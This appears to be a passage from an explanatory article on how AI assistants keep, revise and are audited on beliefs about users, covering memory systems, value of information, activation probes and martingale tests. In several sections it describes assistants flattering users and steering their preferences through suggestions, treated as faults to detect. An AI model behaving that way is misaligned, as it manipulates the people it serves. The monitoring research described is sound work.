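| The agent no longer sees evidence against its belief | Try other options, ask, or check on a schedule | Interruptions and some worse suggestions |
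| An outdated note is still in use | Judge old notes when new information arrives | Losing notes that are still correct |
| The agent counts its own guess as evidence | Record where each belief came from and discount prompted answers | Slower learning |
| The agent's suggestions change what the person wants | Ask before suggesting, in neutral words | Less help for people who have no view yet |

### When a question is worth the interruption

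Suppose the travel assistant's principal loses $20 in time or money if it books the wrong kind of trip, and values the attention needed to answer a question at $2. If the assistant is 80% sure that the principal prefers cheap trips and books one without asking, the expected loss is 0.2 × $20 = $4. A truthful answer would remove that loss, so the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the decision from having the answer, is $4. This is more than the $2 of attention, so the assistant should ask.

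People sometimes answer inaccurately, for example because they misread the question or are thinking of a different trip. If the answer matches the preference 90% of the time, an assistant that follows it still expects to lose 0.1 × $20 = $2.

| Belief in "cheap" | Value of a question if the answer is always right | Value if the answer is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10 | $8 |
| 80% | $4 | $2 |
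| 90% | $2 | 0 |
| 95% | $1 | 0 |
| 99.9% | $0.02 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column are exact. An assistant that starts out 95% sure of "cheap" would still be 68% sure after the answer "fast", so it would book the cheap trip anyway. A single answer therefore has no value to an agent that is more confident in its belief than in the answer.

An answer can also help with later trips. If the same preference governs the next 20 trips, a truthful answer is worth 20 times as much. That is $20 when the agent is 95% confident in its belief, which easily justifies the interruption, but only $0.40 when it is 99.9% confident.

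All these figures use the assistant's own probabilities. If the principal actually prefers fast trips, the assistant books the wrong trip every time, and a truthful answer would save them $400 over 20 trips. But an assistant that is 99.9% sure of "cheap" values that answer at $0.40, and one that is completely sure values it at zero, however much is at stake. The value of information is therefore a good guide for an agent that knows it is unsure, but it gives an agent that is certain and wrong no reason to ask.

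### Exploration and scheduled checks

Exploration means sometimes choosing an option that doesn't look best, in order to learn about it. The assistant that gave up on fast trips after a single refusal estimates that the principal approves a third of them, and knows that the principal approves 60% of cheap trips. Suppose it still offers a fast trip one time in 20. If its estimate is right, it loses (0.60 − 0.33) ÷ 20, or about 0.013 approvals per trip. If the principal really approves 80% of fast trips, three approvals in a row would raise the estimate to two thirds, and the assistant would switch to fast trips and gain an average of 0.2 approvals on every later trip.

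At that rate, though, the assistant needs about 60 trips to offer a fast train three times. Asking the principal could settle the matter at once, but exploration shows what they do rather than what they say. The assistant can make exploration even less disruptive by showing a fast train next to the cheap one, since the principal can ignore the fast one.

A scheduled check is a question that the agent asks at fixed intervals, however confident it is. Suppose there is a 1% chance before each trip that the principal's preference flips, and the assistant can't tell from the bookings because it offers only one kind of trip. It asks before every nth trip and gets a truthful answer. A change that happens between checks then goes unnoticed for (n − 1) ÷ 2 trips on average, so the cost per trip is roughly:

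$2 ÷ n + 0.01 × $20 × (n − 1) ÷ 2

The total cost per trip is lowest, at about $0.80, when the assistant asks once every four or five trips. Asking before every trip costs $2 per trip. Never asking eventually costs about $10 per trip, because after enough unnoticed changes the assistant is wrong half the time.

An assistant that knew about the 1% chance of a preference change would work out a similar schedule on its own, because its confidence would fall between questions. But a fixed schedule still works if the assistant wrongly believes that preferences never change. Designers can base the interval on how often people's preferences change in general, regardless of what the assistant believes about this person.

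The assistant also has to be able to learn from the answer. If it is 99.9% sure of "cheap" and expects 90% of answers to be accurate, the answer "fast" still leaves it 99.1% sure of "cheap". If its designers cap its confidence at 95%, the first "fast" answer lowers its belief to 68% and a second lowers it to 19%. Scheduled checks therefore need a ceiling on confidence. Any model that allows for change provides one.

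### Choosing what to ask

An agent that has decided to ask still needs a good question. A common measure is expected information gain:

expected information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the preference

Uncertainty here means entropy, the average surprise in bits. The second term screens out irrelevant questions. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking about ice cream to learn someone's taste in films. The answer is hard to predict, but knowing their taste in films wouldn't make it any easier, so the gain is zero.

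Their method applies this measure to language models without retraining them:

1. The model writes out a varied list of hypotheses, such as descriptions of the user's taste. The method discards any that make an earlier answer too improbable and treats the rest as equally likely.
2. The model proposes several multiple-choice questions.
3. For each question, the model estimates how probable each answer would be under each hypothesis, and the method calculates the expected information gain.
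4. The method asks the best question, records the answer and starts again.

Choudhury and colleagues tested their method on the game 20 Questions with six models and three sets of 100 targets. On average, it raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points compared with letting the same models make up their own questions. With GPT-4o, success at guessing celebrities rose from 45% to 86%.

Without the step that discards contradicted hypotheses, GPT-4o's success at guessing animals fell from 93% to 25%, because the model kept proposing animals that earlier answers had ruled out. The gains were smaller when models had five questions to learn the film tastes of 200 simulated users, whose preferences are harder to identify than an animal.

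The same step causes errors when a preference changes. If a user said in March that they disliked horror films but now loves them, the method will discard the correct hypothesis because it conflicts with the March answer. The agent would have to detect the change and set aside the older answers before applying this step.

BED-LLM needs many calls to the model before each question. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) avoids this by training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate a Bayesian program that always asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

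| Task | Before training | After training | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend the user's favorite of 40 films after ten comparisons | 3% | 35% | 41% |
| Work out three hidden circuits from 18 tests | 0% | 93% | 100% |
| Guess a secret word from a list of 40 | 32.0 attempts | 3.4 attempts | 2.3 attempts |

The trained model writes down its current belief before each question. A version that learned only the program's questions and final answers recommended the best film 8.5% of the time, compared with 35% for the model that writes down its beliefs. It gathered much of the necessary information through its questions but usually couldn't use the answers to pick the best film.

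In about 2% of the word games, the model mistakenly crossed the secret word off its written list of remaining candidates, then repeated one wrong guess until it ran out of attempts. This is a small example of an agent that is certain and wrong, since no question seems to offer any information when only one candidate is left. A rule that restored the full list after a failed guess would have let the model consider the secret word again.

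Li and colleagues also found that a model trained on two of the tasks did no better than an untrained one on the third, so an assistant might need separate training for each kind of preference it has to learn. Expected information gain doesn't account for the cost of a mistake, so an agent still needs the calculation in dollars to decide whether to ask at all.

### Judging old notes when new information arrives

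An assistant with a stale note often already has the evidence against it, so another question may be unnecessary. Chao and colleagues built a prototype memory system, CUPMem, that reconsiders old notes as soon as new information arrives. It files notes under ten areas of life, such as health or transport, and under narrower headings within each. When the user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg, it takes these steps:

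1. It files the injury under health, along with the date, the user's words, and whether the user stated the fact or the system inferred it.
2. It compares the new fact with existing notes under the same heading, and adds to, refines or replaces them.
3. It looks for notes elsewhere that the injury might affect. A language model predicts which other areas to search, such as transport, and a limited search of all the notes serves as a backup.
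4. A language model judges each note that the search found. It can keep the note, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown if the old one is no longer safe to assume and nothing has clearly taken its place. Stale notes go into an archive.
5. When a request arrives, the system works out what the request takes for granted. If the user asks for a maintenance plan because they ride every day, the system blocks that premise and answers from the notes that are still active.

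On *STALE*, this raised GPT-4o mini's average score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The table shows its scores without and with CUPMem.

| Probe | Both messages concern the same attribute | The change affects a different attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the old fact | 30% → 91% | 9.5% → 89% |
| Question that presupposes the old fact | 0% → 78% | 0% → 75% |
| Ordinary request | 11% → 32% | 1.5% → 43% |

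The improvement is smallest for ordinary requests, where Gemini 3.1 Pro did better without any memory system. The step that blocks false premises helps only if the request contains one. "Suggest a commute plan" doesn't, so the model has to account for the injury without that step's help.

A more capable model seems to do this better. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran CUPMem with a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, on 60 cases in which the change affected a different attribute. It handled 75% of the ordinary requests correctly, but each case used about two million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), roughly nine times as many as simpler memory systems used.

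The "unknown" mark lets a system stop assuming the old preference without adopting a new one after a single remark. It also makes questions useful again. An assistant that was 99.9% sure of "cheap" had no reason to ask, but if it marks the preference as unknown and its confidence returns to 50%, a truthful answer is worth $10.

### Waiting for more than one odd choice

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, guard against overreaction by counting the evidence for and against each note. Their system gives every note a key, such as "seat preference", and a value, such as "aisle". An observation with the same key and value supports the note, and one with the same key and a different value counts against it. The system withdraws the note from use in either of two cases:

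- It has at least five observations, and (supporting observations + 1) ÷ (all observations + 2) falls below 0.3.
- It has at least three recent observations, and fewer than 34% of them support the note.

One odd choice therefore can't remove a well-supported note. The second rule keeps an outdated note from staying in place just because it has a long record of support. Under the first rule alone, a note with 20 supporting observations would remain after 48 contradictions in a row.

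Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 50 simulated streams of 160 tasks in which the user's preferences reversed partway through. The version in the table also tries out each new note on a few tasks before relying on it.

| Memory | Success after preferences reversed |
|---|---|
| Keeps every note in use | 0.138 |
| None | 0.837 |
| Withdraws contradicted notes (TEPA) | 0.872 |

Keeping every note was far worse than having no memory. Over the whole stream, TEPA scored 0.910, statistically indistinguishable from the score of an agent with no memory. Withdrawing notes prevented the harm, but the remaining notes brought no measurable benefit. That may be particular to this test, since an agent with no memory already did well on it. In another test, the agent had to choose software tools, and the right tool changed without notice. After the change, TEPA scored 0.950 and an agent without memory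 scored 0.309.

Simple programs made the choices in both tests, so the results show what happens when an agent follows its notes mechanically, whereas a language model might sometimes ignore a bad note. The tests also supplied the correct key for each observation. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the keys in the software test, TEPA's score after the reversal fell to 0.777. This method also wouldn't connect a broken leg with a cycling commute, because the two would have different keys.

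### A change that the system retrieved but didn't recognize

Xiong and colleagues designed TRACE for an agent that leaves a team and returns after the others have changed the plans. A language model looks for later events that might undermine each old note, then checks each suspected conflict against the original messages. On the *STALE* cases in which a change to one attribute affects another, TRACE averaged 52.3% with Qwen3.5-122B, compared with 30.0% for the best of five simpler policies.

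The paper also describes one of TRACE's failures. A user first says that they like familiar destinations and predictable outings. Later, they describe exploring unfamiliar neighborhoods with no list or backup plan, and trying a restaurant they didn't know. The user's cousin then suggests a six-hour guided tour with a minute-by-minute schedule, and the user asks whether to approve the tickets. TRACE retrieved both descriptions but never concluded that the second had invalidated the first. It confirmed the old preference when asked directly, recommended repeat visits, and gave hedged advice about the tour that still relied on the old preference.

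The old note in this case could still be true, since the user might still prefer predictable outings and have tried something different for a while. The conflict is less clear-cut than when a broken leg rules out cycling. A good assistant would have noticed the tension and asked the user about it. TRACE, CUPMem and similar systems depend on a language model to recognize a conflict, and if the model misses it, the old note stays fully in force. A scheduled check could have caught this note without anyone recognizing the conflict first.

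Clearing the memory would also remove the stale note, but it would erase everything else too. With the same model and the same kind of cases, an agent that returned with an empty memory handled 12.5% of ordinary requests correctly, compared with 35% for one that kept everything and 52.5% for TRACE.

### Recording where a belief came from

To avoid double counting, an assistant has to know which of its beliefs rest on its own suggestions. A useful note would record what the principal said or did, when, and what the assistant had suggested beforehand. CUPMem provides part of this by recording dates, evidence and inferences.

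Suppose the principal has booked five cheap trips, one without any prompting and four after the assistant suggested them. If the assistant ignores the difference, each booking multiplies the odds of "prefers cheap" by 4, and the odds reach 4⁵ to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If it knows that the principal goes along with half of its suggestions without thinking, each prompted booking multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The odds are then 4 × 1.5⁴, or about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%.

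The assistant can estimate how often the principal just goes along by comparing trips with and without a suggestion. If they choose cheap trips a share u of the time when unprompted, and accept a share a of cheap suggestions, then:

share of trips on which they just go along = (a − u) ÷ (1 − u)

With u at 80% and a at 90%, the estimate is 50%. It assumes that the two groups of trips are otherwise alike. The assistant must also withhold its suggestion on some trips, so the principal gets less help on those trips and the assistant learns more slowly from prompted bookings.

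Source records also let an agent withdraw everything it inferred from a mistaken belief, an idea that goes back to truth maintenance systems in the 1970s. TRACE applies this idea by restoring a returning agent's private note only if the fact behind it is still valid. When Xiong and colleagues removed this restriction, the average score on *STALE* fell from 52.3% to 42.0%. But a source record doesn't show that a belief is still true. For example, an agent may have a genuine hotel confirmation for a booking that someone has since cancelled.

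### Asking before suggesting

Discounting prompted answers corrects the assistant's belief, but it doesn't undo any effect the prompting had on the principal. The assistant can limit that effect by asking what the principal wants before revealing its guess. In the rating experiments, a displayed prediction seemed to influence people while they were deciding on their answer, so a rating they give before seeing the prediction should be unaffected by it. An answer given first is also better evidence, because the principal can't be repeating the assistant's guess.

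The wording of a question can also affect the answer. "Would you like the cheap train again?" suggests an answer and makes refusing more work than accepting. "Does price or speed matter more on this trip?" offers both options and allows for a change since the last trip. The assistant can also vary which option it mentions first and accept "no preference" as an answer, instead of forcing a choice and storing it as a settled preference.

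A neutral question works only if the principal has a view to report. In the sweater study by Saracay and colleagues, people needed examples or an explanation for some features, and those features varied from person to person. The researchers' benchmark, CoShop, simulates shoppers who start out aware of only a few of their preferences. An agent talks with a shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when given the full preferences at the start, but after a conversation the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any product category.

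Asking more questions isn't a solution, because shoppers can't answer questions about a feature they have never heard of. People also lose patience, so CoShop limits agents to 20 clarifying questions, based on estimates of how many a person will answer before giving up.

Examples and explanations help where questions fail, but they can also influence the answer. If an assistant shows a new traveler three scenic slow trains, the traveler will probably say they like slow trains. The assistant can reduce this risk by choosing varied examples, recording which ones it showed, and asking again on a later trip with different ones. If the answer changes with the examples, the assistant shouldn't yet store it as a preference.

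## What an outside monitor can check

An assistant that is certain of a wrong belief has no reason to check it, so an outside monitor may have to. The monitor could be a separate program, the company that runs the assistant, or the principal.

### Comparing the profile with the person

The most direct check is to compare the agent's notes with facts about the principal that the monitor learned independently. *MEMPROBE* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this with 50 simulated users. Each user has 31 hidden attributes, such as a preference for blunt feedback or an early experience that still affects their decisions. The agent helps each user with 31 ordinary tasks, each of which gives the user a chance to reveal one attribute without naming it. A language model then tries to reconstruct every attribute from the agent's memory alone, and a language model judge scores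 each attempt from 0 to 1.

| Memory | Tasks completed | Average score from all the notes | Average score from the five notes the system retrieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 0 | – |
| A-Mem | 99.9% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Every message, word for word | 99.9% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Mem0 | 99.9% | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The agent with no memory completed as many tasks as the others and matched users' preferences nearly as well. A monitor that only tracked completed tasks would miss an empty profile and could miss a wrong one. A fifth system wrote so many long notes that they no longer fit into the auditing model's input, and its score based on all the notes fell to 0.13.

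The audit can also show where information got lost. The auditing model recovered 950 of the 1,550 attributes from A-Mem's full set of notes. According to Ma and colleagues, in 500 of the other 600 cases the memory system had lost something the user revealed, and in the remaining 100 the attribute had never come up. Preferences were the easiest to recover and one-off events the hardest, because the notes often recorded an event but not its consequences. That omission could make stale beliefs harder to spot, since an event such as a broken leg matters mainly for what it changes.

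The simulated users never change, so the benchmark tests for missing or wrong beliefs, not stale ones. An audit of a real assistant could detect stale beliefs if the monitor had newer information than the agent. The monitor should get that information from the principal before the principal sees the agent's notes, because seeing the agent's guess can influence the principal's answer.

### Reading beliefs from a model's activations

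A language model may also hold beliefs about the user that it never writes down. Researchers can look for these beliefs in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They use a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict something, such as whether the user likes short flights. Chen, Wu and colleagues report in *What Kind of User Are You?* that linear probes can predict key facts about users from the activations of several open-weight chatbots.

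Tsvilodub and colleagues studied two copies of Gemma trained on the flight task, one on the Bayesian program's guesses and one on the true answers. They tested whether each copy uses the beliefs that a probe can read from it. The probes recovered beliefs about the user from both copies, though less accurately from the one trained on the true answers. The researchers then fed the decoded beliefs into an ordinary program that calculated the best flight. They also overwrote part of each model's activations with a different belief and checked whether its recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. A model that ignored the edit would score 50% on this last test.

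| Trained on | Model's agreement with the Bayesian program | Agreement when a program uses the decoded beliefs | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bayesian program's guesses | 84% | 86% | 77% |
| The true answers | 69% | 78% | 52% |

The copy trained on true answers contained information about the user that it didn't fully use. A monitor relying on the probe alone would overestimate how well that copy would serve the user. Even in the Bayesian copy, a belief could be read from the upper layers, but editing it there didn't change the recommendation. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that it affects behavior.

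A failed edit doesn't prove that a belief is unused, either. Editing one layer at one position in the text did nothing, and the researchers had to edit eight layers at 33 positions to get the effect in the table. They chose those places to suit the Bayesian copy, which may partly explain the other copy's low score.

Probes can also mismeasure a model's confidence. When three of the user's choices were random, the decoded beliefs were much more certain than Bayes' rule allows. A simple rescaling removed most of the discrepancy, so the error may come from the probes, which the researchers had fitted to data without noise. A monitor could mistake such a probe error for overconfidence in the assistant.

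In the flight task, the Bayesian program provides the right answers for fitting a probe. An ordinary conversation doesn't provide them, because the monitor wants to know what the model believes about the user, which may differ from the truth. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. The method compresses the activations from a conversation into 128 numbers and trains the compression so that a second copy of the model, which hasn't seen the conversation, gives the same answers when it receives those numbers.

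Editing the belief through this compressed form changed 78% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 21% for editing the activations directly and 13% for a random edit. It also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes, so this kind of edit doesn't test a single belief in isolation.

Holmov and colleagues also fitted probes in a more common way, on messages where users stated or strongly hinted at their attributes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored at least 0.98 on similar messages but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. A monitor should therefore test its probes on the kind of conversation it will monitor.

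Patterns in activations can be misleading in another way. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) found that a model's activations sorted written user profiles into clear groups, but the groups reflected the wording of the profiles and matched the genres that 1,500 users reviewed no better than chance.

Probes may still detect a change that a direct question would miss. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes an experiment with a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, in which a new user of a different age took over partway through a conversation. Probes showed that the model's belief about the user's age changed immediately if someone announced the switch, and usually within about one turn otherwise. But when asked for the user's age group, the model tended to answer "child", even though its activations distinguished the groups well.

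Researchers have also proposed showing users a dashboard of what a chatbot has inferred about them. The user is best placed to notice that "prefers cheap trips" is wrong. The dashboard, too, should collect the user's own view before it displays anything. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate model to predict a language model's behavior from its activations, to address the gap between readable beliefs and behavior. This training rewards readings that help predict behavior.

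### Testing whether revisions are predictable

A monitor can look for faulty reasoning without knowing what the principal wants. For a fixed quantity, Bayes' rule implies:

average belief after the next piece of evidence = belief now

An agent's current belief should equal the average of its possible future beliefs, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to what it might observe. A sequence of beliefs with this property is called a martingale. If an agent expects the next booking to make it more confident, it should already be more confident.

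Suppose the travel assistant is 80% sure that its principal prefers cheap trips to fast ones, and expects the principal to follow their preference 80% of the time. It then expects a cheap booking with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A cheap booking would raise its belief to 94.1%, and a fast one would lower it to 50%. The probability-weighted average of these two beliefs is 0.68 × 94.1% + 0.32 × 50% = 80%, the same as its current belief.

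If the assistant misreads half of the bookings that contradict its current view, its belief ends up at 94.1% in 84% of cases and at 50% in the other 16%, for an average of 87.1%. If it had started at 20%, the average would be 12.9%. Either way, its belief moves on average about seven points further in the direction it already leaned.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure this tendency, which they call belief entrenchment, by fitting a straight line to many revisions:

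revision = M × current belief + constant

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, should be zero for a Bayesian and is positive if revisions tend to favor the current view. For the assistant that misreads bookings, the average revision is +0.071 at a belief of 0.8 and −0.071 at 0.2, so M is 0.142 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.24.

He et al. applied the score to six language models as they reasoned step by step about future events, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. M averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference overall. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study concerns their reasoning about the world, not their beliefs about users.

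A positive score doesn't always indicate bias. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that each of many principals prefers cheap trips, and it updates perfectly, but 95% of them do. Its belief will rise to 84% on average, because it started out underconfident. If only 60% do, its belief will fall to 75% on average. In the forecasting tests, forecasts were less accurate when scores were further from zero, which suggests that those scores reflect a real fault in reasoning.

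Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, provide a companion test. They show that, for a Bayesian, two quantities are equal on average:

(new belief − old belief)² = old belief × (1 − old belief) − new belief × (1 − new belief)

The left side measures how far the belief moved, and the right side measures how much uncertainty fell. For the unbiased assistant that starts at 80%, both average 0.042. For the assistant that misreads bookings, the movement averages 0.031 and the drop in uncertainty averages 0.073, so it becomes more certain than its changes in belief justify.

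Both tests measure how beliefs change, so they can't detect a wrong belief that has stopped changing. The assistant that has given up on fast trips never revises its estimate for them, so it passes both tests.

### Comparing stated beliefs with Bayes' rule

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that doesn't require a series of revisions. The test asks a model for four probabilities: that a claim is true, that some piece of evidence would appear if the claim were true, that it would appear if the claim were false, and that the claim is true given the evidence. Bayes' rule determines what the fourth should be from the first three. If the travel assistant gave the probabilities in the example above but answered that a fast booking would leave it 75% sure of "cheap", that answer would be 25 points too high.

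The method also separates flattery from learning. A user's opinion can be real evidence, so a model that moves toward it isn't necessarily flattering the user. Atwell and colleagues therefore compare the model's answer when the user holds an opinion with its answer when a named third party holds the same one. Attributing the opinion to the user instead of the third party raised a 50% answer to only about 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, but to 76% for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model.

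Hearing the user's opinion usually made a model's answers less consistent with Bayes' rule if the model had already overreacted to the evidence, and more consistent if it had underreacted. Averaging the two cases can therefore hide the effect. A model can also pass a test of consistency with Bayes' rule while holding false assumptions. For example, an assistant that wrongly believes its principal never just goes along with suggestions will pass if it applies Bayes' rule correctly to that belief.

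### When the preference itself can change

The martingale property applies to a fixed quantity, but a principal's current preference can change. If there is a 5% chance that the preference flips before each trip, an assistant that is 80% sure of "cheap" now should be 77% sure just before the next trip. One that is 20% sure should move to 23%. Even perfect reasoning then gives a score of −0.1, which could cancel a moderate bias toward the current view.

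The monitor can avoid this problem by testing beliefs about a specific time, such as whether the principal preferred cheap trips in March, because those beliefs should follow the rule.

The assistant's influence has the opposite effect. Suppose its suggestions persuade a tenth of the principals who preferred fast trips to prefer cheap ones. Its confidence that a principal prefers cheap trips should then rise from 80% to 82% on average, even if it reasons correctly. A positive score for beliefs about current preferences may therefore mean that the assistant is changing people's preferences.

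### Comparing the agent with a control

*MEMPROBE* includes an agent without memory as a control. A monitor can similarly test the effect of a single belief by giving the same request to two copies of the assistant, one with the note that records the belief and one without it. A consistent difference between the copies shows that the note affects behavior, but the monitor needs the principal's response to learn whether the effect is good.

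A self-confirming belief calls for a different comparison. The assistant that offers only cheap trips is right about how often the principal approves them. If the monitor only watches, it sees the same data whether the principal would approve 33% of fast trips or 80%, so no analysis of those data can distinguish the two. But if the assistant has to offer a fast trip on a random tenth of occasions, the difference appears:

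| Offer | Approval rate the assistant expects | Actual approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap trips, which the assistant chooses | 60% | 60% |
| Fast trips, on random occasions | 33% | 80% |

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm if the principal approves at least four of the first five random offers. If the assistant's estimate is right, this rule raises a false alarm 4.5% of the time. If the principal actually approves 80% of fast trips, it detects the error 74% of the time. Five offers take about 50 trips with one principal. A monitor of 1,000 assistants could make one random offer to each principal and quickly learn whether the assistants as a group underrate fast trips, though not which ones are wrong.

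The occasions have to be chosen at random. If the assistant chose them, it might offer fast trips only when they cost little more than cheap ones, and a high approval rate would then be weak evidence about other days.

To check whether the assistant has gradually changed what the principal wants, the monitor needs to randomize people rather than individual trips, because a changed taste affects every trip. It can then compare principals who receive suggestions with others who never do. If the two groups start out alike and their unprompted choices drift apart, the suggestions are the likely cause.

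### Blind spots and private data

A monitor can be limited to the same hypotheses as the agent. If its audit covers only price and speed, it won't discover that the principal cares about arriving before dark. The method of Holmov and colleagues covers 13 attributes, and a probe for education or gender can't reveal a belief about daylight. A monitor built on a similar language model may also find the same wrong explanation plausible. Asking the principal open questions helps, because the answers can include things neither system considered.

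A monitor may see only the evidence that the agent generated. For example, if a travel assistant's booking log doesn't show that fast trains were sold out, the monitor will mistake the cheap bookings for a preference, just as the assistant did. The monitor needs a source that the agent doesn't control, such as the railway's records, random offers or conversations with the principal.

That source usually contains private data. A full audit might require a second record of someone's health, finances and habits, possibly more accurate than the first. Ma and colleagues used simulated users partly to avoid this. Probes can also create a permanent record of a model's unstated guesses about someone's gender or education.

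Some checks need less personal information. The *BASIL* questions can use invented users, and a randomized comparison needs only the offers and the responses. Principals can also audit their own profiles by writing down what they want before reading the assistant's notes and then comparing the two, so nobody else has to see either one.
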